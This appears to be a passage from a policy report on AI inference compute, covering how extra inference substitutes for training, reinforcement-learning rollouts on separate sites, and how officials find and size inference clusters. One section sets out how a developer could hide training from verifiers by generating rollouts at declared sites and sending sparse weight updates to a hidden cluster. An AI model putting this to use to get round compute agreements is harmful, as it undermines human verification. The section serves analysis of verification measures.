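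The plateau depends on the model, the task and the software around the model, and an operator can sometimes move it without further training. Officials should not assume that a frontier model's published score is close to its limit. The evidence gives less cause for concern about a model as small as the one in Ord's example. The Institute tested leading models released from April 2025 onwards, and the two oldest it ran on FrontierMath levelled off earlier than the newer ones. None of these studies gave a 10^24 model 10,000 times its normal running compute and compared it with a model trained on 10^27.

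### Whether a larger model gains more

If small models gained as much from extra inference as large ones, training compute would slowly lose its value as a warning sign. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a fairly clean test of this, because OpenAI released both on the same day and each has settings for how long it reasons. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train (4.9 × 10^24 FLOP versus 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP).

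Ruiloba Portilla compared the scores of a larger and a smaller model at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but the benefit of longer reasoning varied widely between tests. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it to do well. In general, the larger model gained more on harder tests.

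Each of these slopes comes from only two points, so the ratio of 5.15 could easily change with more data. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks. The gpt-oss results suggest the opposite for small models, which gain least from extra inference on those tasks. This is reassuring for a regulator worried about small models on large clusters, since the most dangerous tasks are likely to be hard.

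McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern across generations of models, though they did not measure training compute. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks analysed, and on several the gains were concentrated among the harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench. The number of tokens they needed fell less consistently. The same inference cluster is therefore likely to add more capability when its owner has a more recent model.

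### Many attempts and a reliable check

Ruiloba Portilla studied single test runs and left out repeated sampling with filtering, in which a model makes many attempts and some procedure selects the best. An inference cluster suits this method because its servers can make the attempts separately.

The arithmetic is simple when a reliable check exists. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

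1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts give it a 63 percent chance of at least one solution, and 10,000 make a solution almost certain. Problems vary in difficulty, so a larger cluster solves some that a smaller one would miss. The gains stop when the only problems left are ones the model can't solve in any number of attempts.

Without a reliable check, the operator may have a correct answer somewhere among 10,000 and be unable to find it. Villalobos and Atkinson found that AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming model, kept improving with more samples when any correct program among them counted, but levelled off when it could submit only ten. With that limit, it took about 1.45 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute to replace 1 order of magnitude of training compute. On an easier mathematics benchmark, more samples eventually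 stopped helping even with unlimited attempts.

The Institute's results show that extra compute helps more when answers can be checked, and that an imperfect check can also help. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. On some benchmarks in a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the performance lost without that feedback. Separate attempts worked best on question-answering tests and less well on tasks with a persistent environment, such as a computer in which each action affects the next. In those tasks, a single long attempt can build on earlier progress.

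Epoch AI notes that Ord's estimates of the returns to inference focus on longer reasoning and mostly leave out selecting the best of many attempts, so the true returns may be higher. This omission is the largest gap in the evidence on thresholds. Hacking is a worrying case because attackers can see whether an attempt has worked, though a failed attempt on a live system may alert the defender. For tasks where success can be checked this way, the wide range of trade-offs between training and inference compute in the 2023 study may be closer to the truth than the plateaus in single runs.

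### Many copies at once

A cluster also adds capability by doing more work of the same quality. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* starts by assuming that twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much output. This is reasonable for separate tasks, such as answering customers or testing many pieces of software, but less so when each step of a project depends on the one before.

Inference scaling reduces the number of copies of a model a site can support. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. All the copies could instead keep running but take 100 times as long per task, which would reduce the work done per day by the same amount.

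Ord's comparison with an equally capable model that needs no extra inference probably overstates the loss in output. That model would have had more training and would usually be larger, so each of its tokens would take more compute. Under the 0.7 rule, it would need about 25 times the training compute, and by the square-root rule each token would then take about five times as much compute. The site would therefore produce about a twentieth of the output it would get from running the larger model, rather than a hundredth.

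The example site could generate roughly 130 million tokens per second with DeepSeek-V3, enough for 2.6 million copies each writing 50 tokens per second. If each task used 100 times more tokens, the site would complete only as many tasks as 26,000 copies using the original number of tokens per task. With 10,000 times more tokens per task, that figure would fall to 260 copies. An owner could choose a different balance for each job, making a few attempts with many tokens each at the hardest problems and running many copies with fewer tokens per task for routine work.

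The cost per task should also delay the effects of the first systems that match human workers. Each tenfold increase in inference compute can make a system up to ten times more expensive to run, so the first ones may cost more than the people they could replace. Ord suggests this delay could give policymakers and safety researchers time to study such systems before companies use them widely.

That period may be short. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to score about the same in December. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running a group of benchmarks falls by a median of 73 times a year, but the estimate ranges from 27 to 32,000 depending on how the calculation combines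 and weights the data. Even at Epoch's slower rate, falling costs would offset a hundredfold increase in two to three years. A site that kept its old chips would benefit only from improvements in models and software, so its costs would fall more slowly.

### Agents in OpenAI's own research

Villalobos and Atkinson suggested in 2023 that AI companies might use models with extra inference to speed up their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) has since estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The results varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference systems (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run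 checks*).

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of inference a day on these agents at list prices, according to the November report, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. In mid-August, the median was a little over $600. The increase is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Usage was already rising before then. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median researcher at the company generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

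OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. But running time does not measure useful output, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged success, and the company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

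OpenAI does not expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these measures suggest. When agents take over some tasks, the tasks they cannot do take up more of the researchers' time and limit the pace of the research. Experiments also need chips, which the agents may be using. A company with a separate inference site could use the whole site for agents and keep its training cluster for experiments. A site that never trains a model could therefore still speed up the development of the company's next one.

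Such a site could do a large amount of work even if its agents were unreliable. If 26,000 agents each attempted one two-to-four-hour task a day, at the 46 percent success rate they would complete about 12,000 tasks, equivalent to at least 24,000 hours of human work each day. Someone would still have to find the failures, and few research organisations have 26,000 suitable tasks to assign each day. The site's value to its owner would depend on how much of the assigning and checking the agents could do themselves. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning still made up only a minimal fraction of its agents' output.

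## When running a model is part of training one

An inference cluster can do part of the training for the next model, as well as speed up its development indirectly by running agents that help with research. Developers rely on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and act as agents, and much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

In pre-training, the developer supplies the text that the model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies only tasks, such as mathematics problems or programs with bugs, and the model produces its own training text by attempting them. Each round has four steps:

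1. Copies of the current model attempt every task several times. Each attempt is a rollout.
2. A program scores the rollouts, for example by checking the final answer or running the code. Where no program can judge the result, another model does.
3. The training machines (the trainer) use the scores to calculate gradients and adjust the weights.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next round begins.

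The first step is inference, and the second is either more inference or work for conventional processors. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) accordingly includes only forward passes in its formula for rollouts, through the model itself and through the scoring model if there is one. Backward passes and gradient synchronisation occur only in the third step.

A common method, group relative policy optimization, compares rollouts of the same task with each other. As Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, explain, a rollout's influence on the update is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times and succeeds 4 times. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation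 is 0.43:

Right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7

Wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6

The update makes the text of the four correct rollouts more likely and the text of the other twelve less likely. If all 16 get the same score, the result is zero for each, and the model learns nothing from the group, although generating it took just as much computation.

### How much of the work is inference

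Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if the trainer used every rollout once, generation would account for a quarter of the operations. Real systems use a larger share of their resources for generation because they discard many rollouts and because memory speed limits generation, so each operation takes longer than in training.

Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which generation took about 70, 85 and over 90 percent of the time for each training step. In their own tests, it took 49 percent for a workload with fairly short answers and 58 percent for one with longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens take 70 percent of computational resources, and predicts that the share will rise as agents take on longer tasks.

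*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) measured runs on large open models, including two Chinese ones, Qwen3 and GLM-5. In a run on a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, 192 chips generated rollouts and 64 did the training. The system started more rollouts than it needed and discarded the unfinished ones once it had a full batch, which wasted 60 percent of those it started. In the GLM-5 run, the chips were split evenly between generation and training, but the tasks were so easy that every rollout succeeded on 55 percent of the problems, and the trainer spent 74 percent of its time waiting for useful data. Another run on Qwen3 used more chips for training than for generation, and its trainer was idle for 30 to 60 percent of the time.

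The share of chip time spent on inference depends on the tasks and the length of the answers, but half or more is normal. According to Gholipour and colleagues, the machines that generate the answers run the same software that companies use to serve customers.

### How little has to travel

Machines that generate rollouts send text to the trainer and receive new weights from it, with no gradients to exchange. At about four bytes per token, a rollout of 10,000 tokens comes to 40 kilobytes. The weights are far larger, at 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, and every copy of the model needs the new version.

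Most of that transfer is unnecessary. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) compared the weights of five small models before and after each training step. About 99 percent were identical at the 16-bit precision that the generating machines use.

Rounding explains this. The trainer stores each weight at 32 bits, but the 16-bit version changes only if the weight moves by more than about 1/256 of its value. Reinforcement learning uses small steps because larger ones make training unstable. A typical step moves a weight by about 3 × 10^-6. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 4 × 10^-5 before its 16-bit version changes, which takes around 13 steps in the same direction.

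The trainer can therefore send only the weights that have changed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced each update from 14 GB to about 140 MB, and the receiving machines ended up with exactly the same weights as after a full transfer. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports a roughly hundredfold reduction without loss. Miahi and Belilovsky used a related method in their largest test to cut traffic between training machines by a factor of more than 100, compared with exchanging gradients at every step.

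### Three runs over slow connections

*ReFlow* (2026) notes that running generation and training at the same time on separate groups of chips is an established design. The two groups are usually in the same data centre, or at least have fast connections. Three projects have tried this design with much slower connections.

In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a central cluster, using rollouts that volunteers around the world generated on their own machines. Sending out the 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes on average. The volunteers kept working with older weights in the meantime, so training lost very little time but used rollouts that were at least two rounds out of date. Generation used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training.

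The resulting model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model Prime Intellect started from. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8 percent, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The run is therefore good evidence that the layout works, but not of how much a model can learn this way.

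In *ECHO-2*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia A100 chips, which rented for $3.06 an hour each. To save money, they generated the rollouts on RTX 5090 gaming chips at $0.35 an hour. Reaching a given mathematics score cost 33 to 36 percent less than it did with all the work in one data centre. Training went well when rollouts could be up to 6 steps old but became unstable when the limit was 11.

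Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* (July 2026) describes a run by the company Pluralis that produced a much larger improvement. Fourteen Macs in France, Switzerland, Ireland and Canada generated rollouts for an 8.3-billion-parameter model, and a single Nvidia B200 trained it. The model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching a collection of research abstracts. On questions it had not seen, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 29 to 63 percent. The trainer published new weights about every ten minutes, and the median update was 82 MB, compared with 9 GB for the full model. No Mac needed data from another Mac, and the trainer usually waited less than two seconds for rollouts.

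Pluralis wants to train models on hardware that people already own, so it has an interest in this result, but it has published the code. A more important reservation is that the models were small. DeepSeek-V3 has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest of them, and each Mac had to hold a complete copy of the model it ran. The runs that Chen and colleagues measured show that separate generation works for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they don't show that it works at that size over slow links. A professional inference site, though, would have far better connections than a household and could spread one copy of a large model over many chips.

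At INTELLECT-2's ratio of inference to training compute, the example site's 95,000 H100e could supply rollouts for a separate training cluster of 21,000 to 24,000 H100e. The site would do about four-fifths of the training run's computing without calculating any gradients.

### Synthetic data

Reinforcement learning requires a steady supply of new weights at the generating site, whereas a site producing synthetic data can run one unchanged model for months. The developer can later use that text to train a different model somewhere else.

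Extra inference compute improves training data. Ord describes how a developer could use a reasoning model to write many proofs and programs, then test them and add the best to the next model's training data. Essays can't be tested this way, but models could edit the drafts at length and grade them. A developer could also use a model to grade human writing and remove the poor material. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on output from many runs of o1.

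Developers usually discard rollouts after using them to update the model, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) investigates them as a second record of what the model learned, alongside the weights. If another model can learn most of the same skills from the rollouts, text leaving an inference site could be nearly as valuable as the trained model.

### AlphaGo Zero and iterated distillation

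In iterated distillation, a developer uses extra inference to improve a model's results, then trains a new model to produce results of similar quality without the extra inference. The developer then repeats the process, starting from the new model.

The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Given a position, its neural network predicted the moves a skilled player would choose and estimated who would win. The network started with random weights. In each round, two copies played 25,000 games against each other, and before every move a search procedure called the network thousands of times to look ahead. The network played much better with search than alone, but needed much more computation per move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and who had won each game. The improved network made the search stronger in the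 next round.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates as about 1,160 rounds. It finished with an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means odds of about ten to one in the leader's favor.

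The final network still reached a professional-level rating of 3,055 without any search. Distillation had therefore moved a great deal of skill into the weights, where using it took little compute. But search added more than 2,000 points, so the distilled network alone was much weaker than the system that trained it.

Ord argues that language models might improve in the same way. A developer would start with a model that gives good quick answers, let it reason at length, and train a new model to reach the resulting answers quickly. Each round could be much shorter than the gap between major pre-training runs. Because a language model's abilities are general, the process might also improve the abilities the model needs to keep improving, which could never happen with a Go program.

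Ord is far from sure that this would work. The gains might stop after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model, take too long or require years of engineering. The method might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. Go has an exact rule for deciding who won, but most of what people want from language models has no such rule. In October 2025, Ord also cited the lack of any visible success by a laboratory using the method on language models as a reason for caution.

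Since then, the data has become much cheaper to produce. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla calculated the 73-fold yearly fall in benchmark costs by finding the cheapest model that reached each score at each date and multiplying its price per token by the tokens it used. At that rate, synthetic text that costs $1 million to generate today would cost about $14,000 in a year. At 27-fold, the low end of the estimates, it would cost about $37,000.

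Developers now build models smaller than the size that would make the best use of their training compute, and train them on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Relative to that optimal size, models have been shrinking by about 40 percent a year. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the conditions for iterated distillation are in place, but that public data cannot show whether any laboratory is doing it.

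The falling cost of generating synthetic data helps most when the data only needs to be of a fixed quality. To keep improving its models round after round, a developer would need output from its best current model, produced with a great deal of inference, and the price of that falls more slowly or not at all. Cheap synthetic data is therefore a stronger reason to expect good small models than to expect runaway improvement like AlphaGo Zero's.

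### Why limits on communication may not be enough

Restricting the connections between servers works against ordinary pre-training but is much less effective against reinforcement learning, because the machines that generate rollouts don't exchange gradients.

Suppose an agreement lets a developer run models on its declared sites but forbids training. A developer with a small hidden cluster could calculate the weight updates there and generate the rollouts at the declared sites. With only 5 percent of its chips hidden, it might still train fairly efficiently. The hidden cluster could not process every rollout, but it could skip many of them because they would add little or nothing to training.

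The developer would need to get new weights into the declared sites and rollouts out, despite the limits and any checks on the traffic. The weights are the larger problem. If a verifier limited a 72-chip server to the 10^6 bytes per second it needs for prompts and answers, a full 16-bit copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take over 15 days to arrive. One-hundredth of that amount would take a little under four hours.

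Four hours is still much longer than the ten to twenty minutes between updates in the runs described above, so a limit this strict would probably slow reinforcement learning considerably. It would slow training less for agents whose tasks take hours, because their weights need updating less often. A limit of 10^8 bytes per second, closer to the speed of a fast internet connection, would let the smaller update through in just over two minutes and would hardly slow training. These figures are right only if the saving Miahi and Belilovsky found in models of up to 7 billion parameters also holds for one almost a hundred times larger.

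Stronger verification could make up for much of this weakness. If inspectors could match more than 95 percent of the declared computation to permitted work, the developer could hide little more inference on its declared sites than it already had on the hidden cluster. Wiping the servers' memory every few minutes would remove new weights before they had fully arrived. Recomputing a sample of the outputs very accurately would leave little room for rollouts from an undeclared model. Any one of these measures would probably make such training impractical with current algorithms. Developers would then look for algorithms that need even less communication. Finding them might take a year or more, but perhaps much less if AI systems did most of the research.

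The argument applies only to improving an existing model. Pre-training a new one would still require large exchanges of gradients, and the hidden cluster would have to do nearly all of that work itself. How much this limit matters depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve a model. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, without greatly improving the model, though he calls this evidence inconclusive. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, attribute much of the programming ability of today's coding agents to reinforcement learning. An agreement that stopped pre-training but left reinforcement learning largely unrestricted would probably still allow substantial progress.

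### What is left of "inference-only"

If "inference-only" describes the owner's current choice, it doesn't rule out that a site is helping to train a model. The example site could generate rollouts all year for a cluster in another country and still be accurately described as inference-only.

A limit in the hardware or network gives more assurance, but it can only show that a site is unable to carry out a large pre-training run by itself. The site could still play a part in training. In the Pluralis run, the machines that did the generating needed no connection to each other.

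The remaining option is the promise that others can check, but it must cover more than the type of work the chips do. The operator would have to show which weights the site runs and when they change. A model that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks, whereas the one on the Macs changed about every ten minutes. These records still would not rule out synthetic data for training, because a site can generate it with an approved model that never changes. To check for that, a verifier would have to follow the text after it left the site and find out whether anyone trained on it.

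## Finding inference clusters and estimating their capacity

An official who wants to know what inference capacity a company or country has must usually start with external evidence, such as images, records and public statements. The official then locates the sites, estimates the number of chips from the sites' power or rental cost, and estimates how much of that capacity runs models. The final step, calculating what those chips can produce, is the least certain.

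### What satellite images show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst can recognise in ordinary optical images whose pixels each cover 50 centimetres or less. The main halls are very large buildings, usually with pale, flat roofs. They are surrounded by electricity substations, rows of thin rectangular backup generators, and cooling towers with circular fans several feet across. A similarly large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The guidance is meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, so the example site is near the lower end of its range.

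Images work best for checking a site whose location the analyst already knows. The Federation compared images of a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. The planned capacity was 100 MW, the same as the example site's.

| Khazna's announcement | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| October 2024: construction has begun | A marked perimeter and disturbed ground, as announced |
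| October 2024: the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | Work on the roof still under way in November 2025 |
| April 2025: the steel structures are complete | Unfinished foundations on April 3, and steelwork only nearing completion in August |
| April 2025: the initial phase will finish in December 2026 | Progress consistent with that date |

Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". But an official who relied on the first announcement would have counted 100 MW toward the country's capacity more than a year too early.

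xAI was permitted 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Colossus also shows how analysts estimate power from images. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third looked about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility's later announcements were close to this estimate. Analysts can also count cooling units, since almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. For Colossus, this method gave 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The range is wide because images don't show how fast the fans turn. Some Amazon sites may have no clearly visible cooling equipment to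 count.

### Records that can reveal a site

Governments can also use sources that don't require the other side's consent, which arms-control specialists call national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five of them.

| Source | What it might reveal | How an owner could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground, or release the heat into a large body of water |
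| Energy monitoring | Consumption that declared sites do not explain | Mask the load, or build inside a power station |
| Customs data | More imported chips than declared sites need | Make chips domestically, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Undeclared sites and operations | Keep the staff small and the work secret |

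Customs data is particularly useful because it gives a total to compare with the known sites. Epoch AI maintains a database that combines customs records with domestic production to estimate where the world's AI chips are. An official could subtract the capacity of the known sites from a country's total to estimate how much is still to be found.

Some of that remainder will be chips awaiting installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. A gap of 20 to 40 percent between imported chips and those at known sites may therefore mean only that the country has been buying quickly.

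### Why inference is harder to find

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100e, enough to fill about 180 sites like the example. The United States alone has 5,427 data centres, though most presumably do little AI work. The Federation doubts that analysts can find even very large AI sites from images alone unless they already know where to look.

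Inference clusters are harder to find than training clusters because they don't need a large site. Large-scale training ordinarily requires fast connections between many chips, although low-communication methods weaken that requirement. For inference, each copy of a model can run on its own. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) chips can hold a very large model and draws about 150 kW. An owner could divide the example site's 100 MW among twenty 5 MW buildings, or put a few racks in each of several hundred ordinary commercial buildings, and users would notice little difference. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that national technical means work poorly against computing capacity spread over many small sites.

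The company running a model often does not own the data center. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their capacity from cloud companies. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100 equivalents, from xAI's parent company, SpaceX. An analyst using overhead images could have counted the site's turbines correctly and still misidentified the company using it.

Cloud companies also run other developers' models on their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's capacity for serving OpenAI's models may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch's total for OpenAI probably excludes this capacity, while Anthropic's total includes the equivalent capacity at its cloud partners because Anthropic pays for it. Two companies with the same reported total could therefore have quite different capacity for serving their models. For rented chips, contracts and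 invoices are better evidence than images.

Monitoring only the best-known laboratories would also be insufficient, because the five developers with the most computing capacity probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest includes capacity used by companies serving open models that they may not have trained, and capacity used for recommendation systems and other work outside the scope of most AI rules.

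### Whether the daily load reveals serving

People use chatbots and coding tools more at some hours than others, so a cluster that runs these tools might draw more power at busy times. A large training run continues day and night. If the difference were visible in the power a site draws from the grid, an official could tell inference from training without entering the site.

There is indirect evidence of a daily cycle. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. But these measures also flatten the load. DeepSeek moves some servers to research and training at night, so its electricity use could stay fairly steady while the type of work changes. Agents that run overnight, customers in several time zones, and rollouts for reinforcement learning would have a similar effect.

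A strong daily rise and fall in power use is a reason to suspect serving, while a steady load is compatible with either serving or training. This conclusion is based on how companies behave, not on measured loads at known sites. Wasil and colleagues think coarse energy data may reveal only large violations, and that identifying unauthorised training may need more precise measurements. Readings taken inside the site are far more detailed.

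Thermal images might show whether a finished site is operating. In ordinary optical images, a running data centre looks much like an idle one. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation recommends research on thermal images, but heat alone would not show what the chips were doing.

### From power to chips

OpenAI is the best test case because it has published its total power capacity. Epoch AI converts this into chips using the electricity each type of server needs. An H100 or H200, from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, accounts for 1,275 watts of server power, and a GB200 for 1,833 watts. Networking and other computing equipment add about 14 percent. One GB200 has the rated 8-bit speed of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of each supports:

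Hopper: 1,000,000 / (1,275 × 1.14) × 1 ≈ 690 H100e

GB200: 1,000,000 / (1,833 × 1.14) × 2.53 ≈ 1,210 H100e

The same building can therefore hold about 75 percent more computing capacity if its owner fills it with the newer chips. The example site's figure of 945 H100e per megawatt comes from a mix of the newer and older chips.

OpenAI's reported capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's calculation for the last date has three stages:

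1. It corrects the reported power. The figure may be off by up to 50 MW because of rounding, and OpenAI's own total may be slightly inaccurate. There is also a 10 percent chance that it includes cooling and other building loads, which would make the power available for computing considerably lower. The median after these corrections is 1,950 MW.
2. It assigns chips to the power added each year, assuming that OpenAI received the same mix that Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier.
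3. It divides each share of the power by the watts per chip and adds up the H100e.

Epoch AI's estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Multiplying 1,950 MW by 945 H100e per MW would give 1.84 million. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, probably in part because the 945 figure leaves out OpenAI's older and less efficient A100 chips. The allowance for networking and the assumed delay in installing chips can each change the estimate by roughly 15 percent in either direction.

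### From spending to chips

The second method estimates capacity from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending grew during 2025, the year's total understates the rate by December. If growth was smooth, that rate was about $24 billion a year, or $2.8 million an hour. Epoch AI's estimate from spending is 1.64 million H100e (90 percent interval: 1.14 to 2.41 million), which would imply a price of about $1.70 per H100e per hour.

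The two estimates for OpenAI differ by only 6 percent, but that is partly luck. The two methods are further apart for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

Anthropic's figures are less consistent. A leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was $6.8 billion, only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip by using Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The memo may also be wrong, since it came from a competitor. Epoch AI relies mainly on the power figure and estimates Anthropic's capacity at 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

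An official should estimate capacity from both power and cloud bills where possible. If the two estimates disagree, the first things to check are the timing of new capacity and the type of chip. Power is usually the better starting point for a single site, because a company's cloud bill covers all its sites.

If a site's operator has published nothing, an analyst may estimate the site's power by counting cooling units. At 945 H100e per megawatt, the estimate of 200 to 500 MW for Colossus would mean about 190,000 to 470,000 H100e, before subtracting the power used for cooling. Company statements imply about 276,000. An outside estimate of the example site with the same proportional uncertainty would range from 67 to 167 MW. An analyst who also didn't know the chip generation could say only that the site had between 46,000 and 202,000 H100e.

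### How much of the capacity runs models

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing capacity roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. R&D had the larger share in 2024. An even split of 1.74 million H100e would leave about 870,000 for inference, roughly nine times the capacity of the example site. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training in 2025, so its inference share was probably lower.

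These shares follow company budgets, which count only serving customers as "inference". "Research and development" also includes a great deal of running models, for rollouts, synthetic data and research agents. If a third of OpenAI's research capacity went to such work, about two-thirds of its chips would have been running models at any time, rather than the half budgeted for inference. The one-third is only an illustration, because OpenAI does not publish the breakdown.

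Officials can use the budget share to work out who could serve the public with these chips, but they need records of the actual work to determine how many chips are calculating gradients.

Inference capacity is also growing faster than the number of H100e. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A register that recorded only each cluster's H100e would have missed that improvement, because H100e doesn't account for memory speed.

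Epoch AI projected in May 2026 that the world's token output, for a fixed model and text length, would grow 3.4-fold a year until 2032. At that rate, output at the end of 2030 would be about 450 times its level at the end of 2025. At the November rates, five years of growth would multiply computing capacity by about 120 and agent capacity by about 2,100. These figures differ too much to support a precise forecast for 2030.

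Even the lowest would be hard to finance. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories are using most of the world's capacity, they could keep expanding their capacity fourfold a year only if that spending more than doubled annually. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

### Tokens per day at the example site

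The example site has about 24,000 Blackwell chips and 35,000 Hopper chips. An earlier estimate of 130 million tokens per second treated every H100e alike. Calculating throughput separately for each generation gives a better estimate.

Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Blackwell GB200s running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters. Each request has 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer. To serve B users at once, the rack needs about 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of memory traffic. The chips can do both at the same time, so the slower one determines the total. The two times are equal at about 870 users, when the rack would generate 870,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or about 670,000 per second.

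Real systems are slower. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that chips reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. Adjusting for this gives an estimate of 400,000 tokens per second per rack. This is still an extrapolation, because even the largest run used much less than a full rack. At that rate, the site's 24,000 Blackwell chips would fill 333 racks and generate about 133 million tokens per second.

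For Hopper, the speeds LMSYS measured with DeepSeek-V3 can be reused. With eight prompt tokens for every generated one, about 77 percent of the servers would have to process prompts. The other 23 percent would generate about 22 million tokens per second. The site's total is then 155 million.

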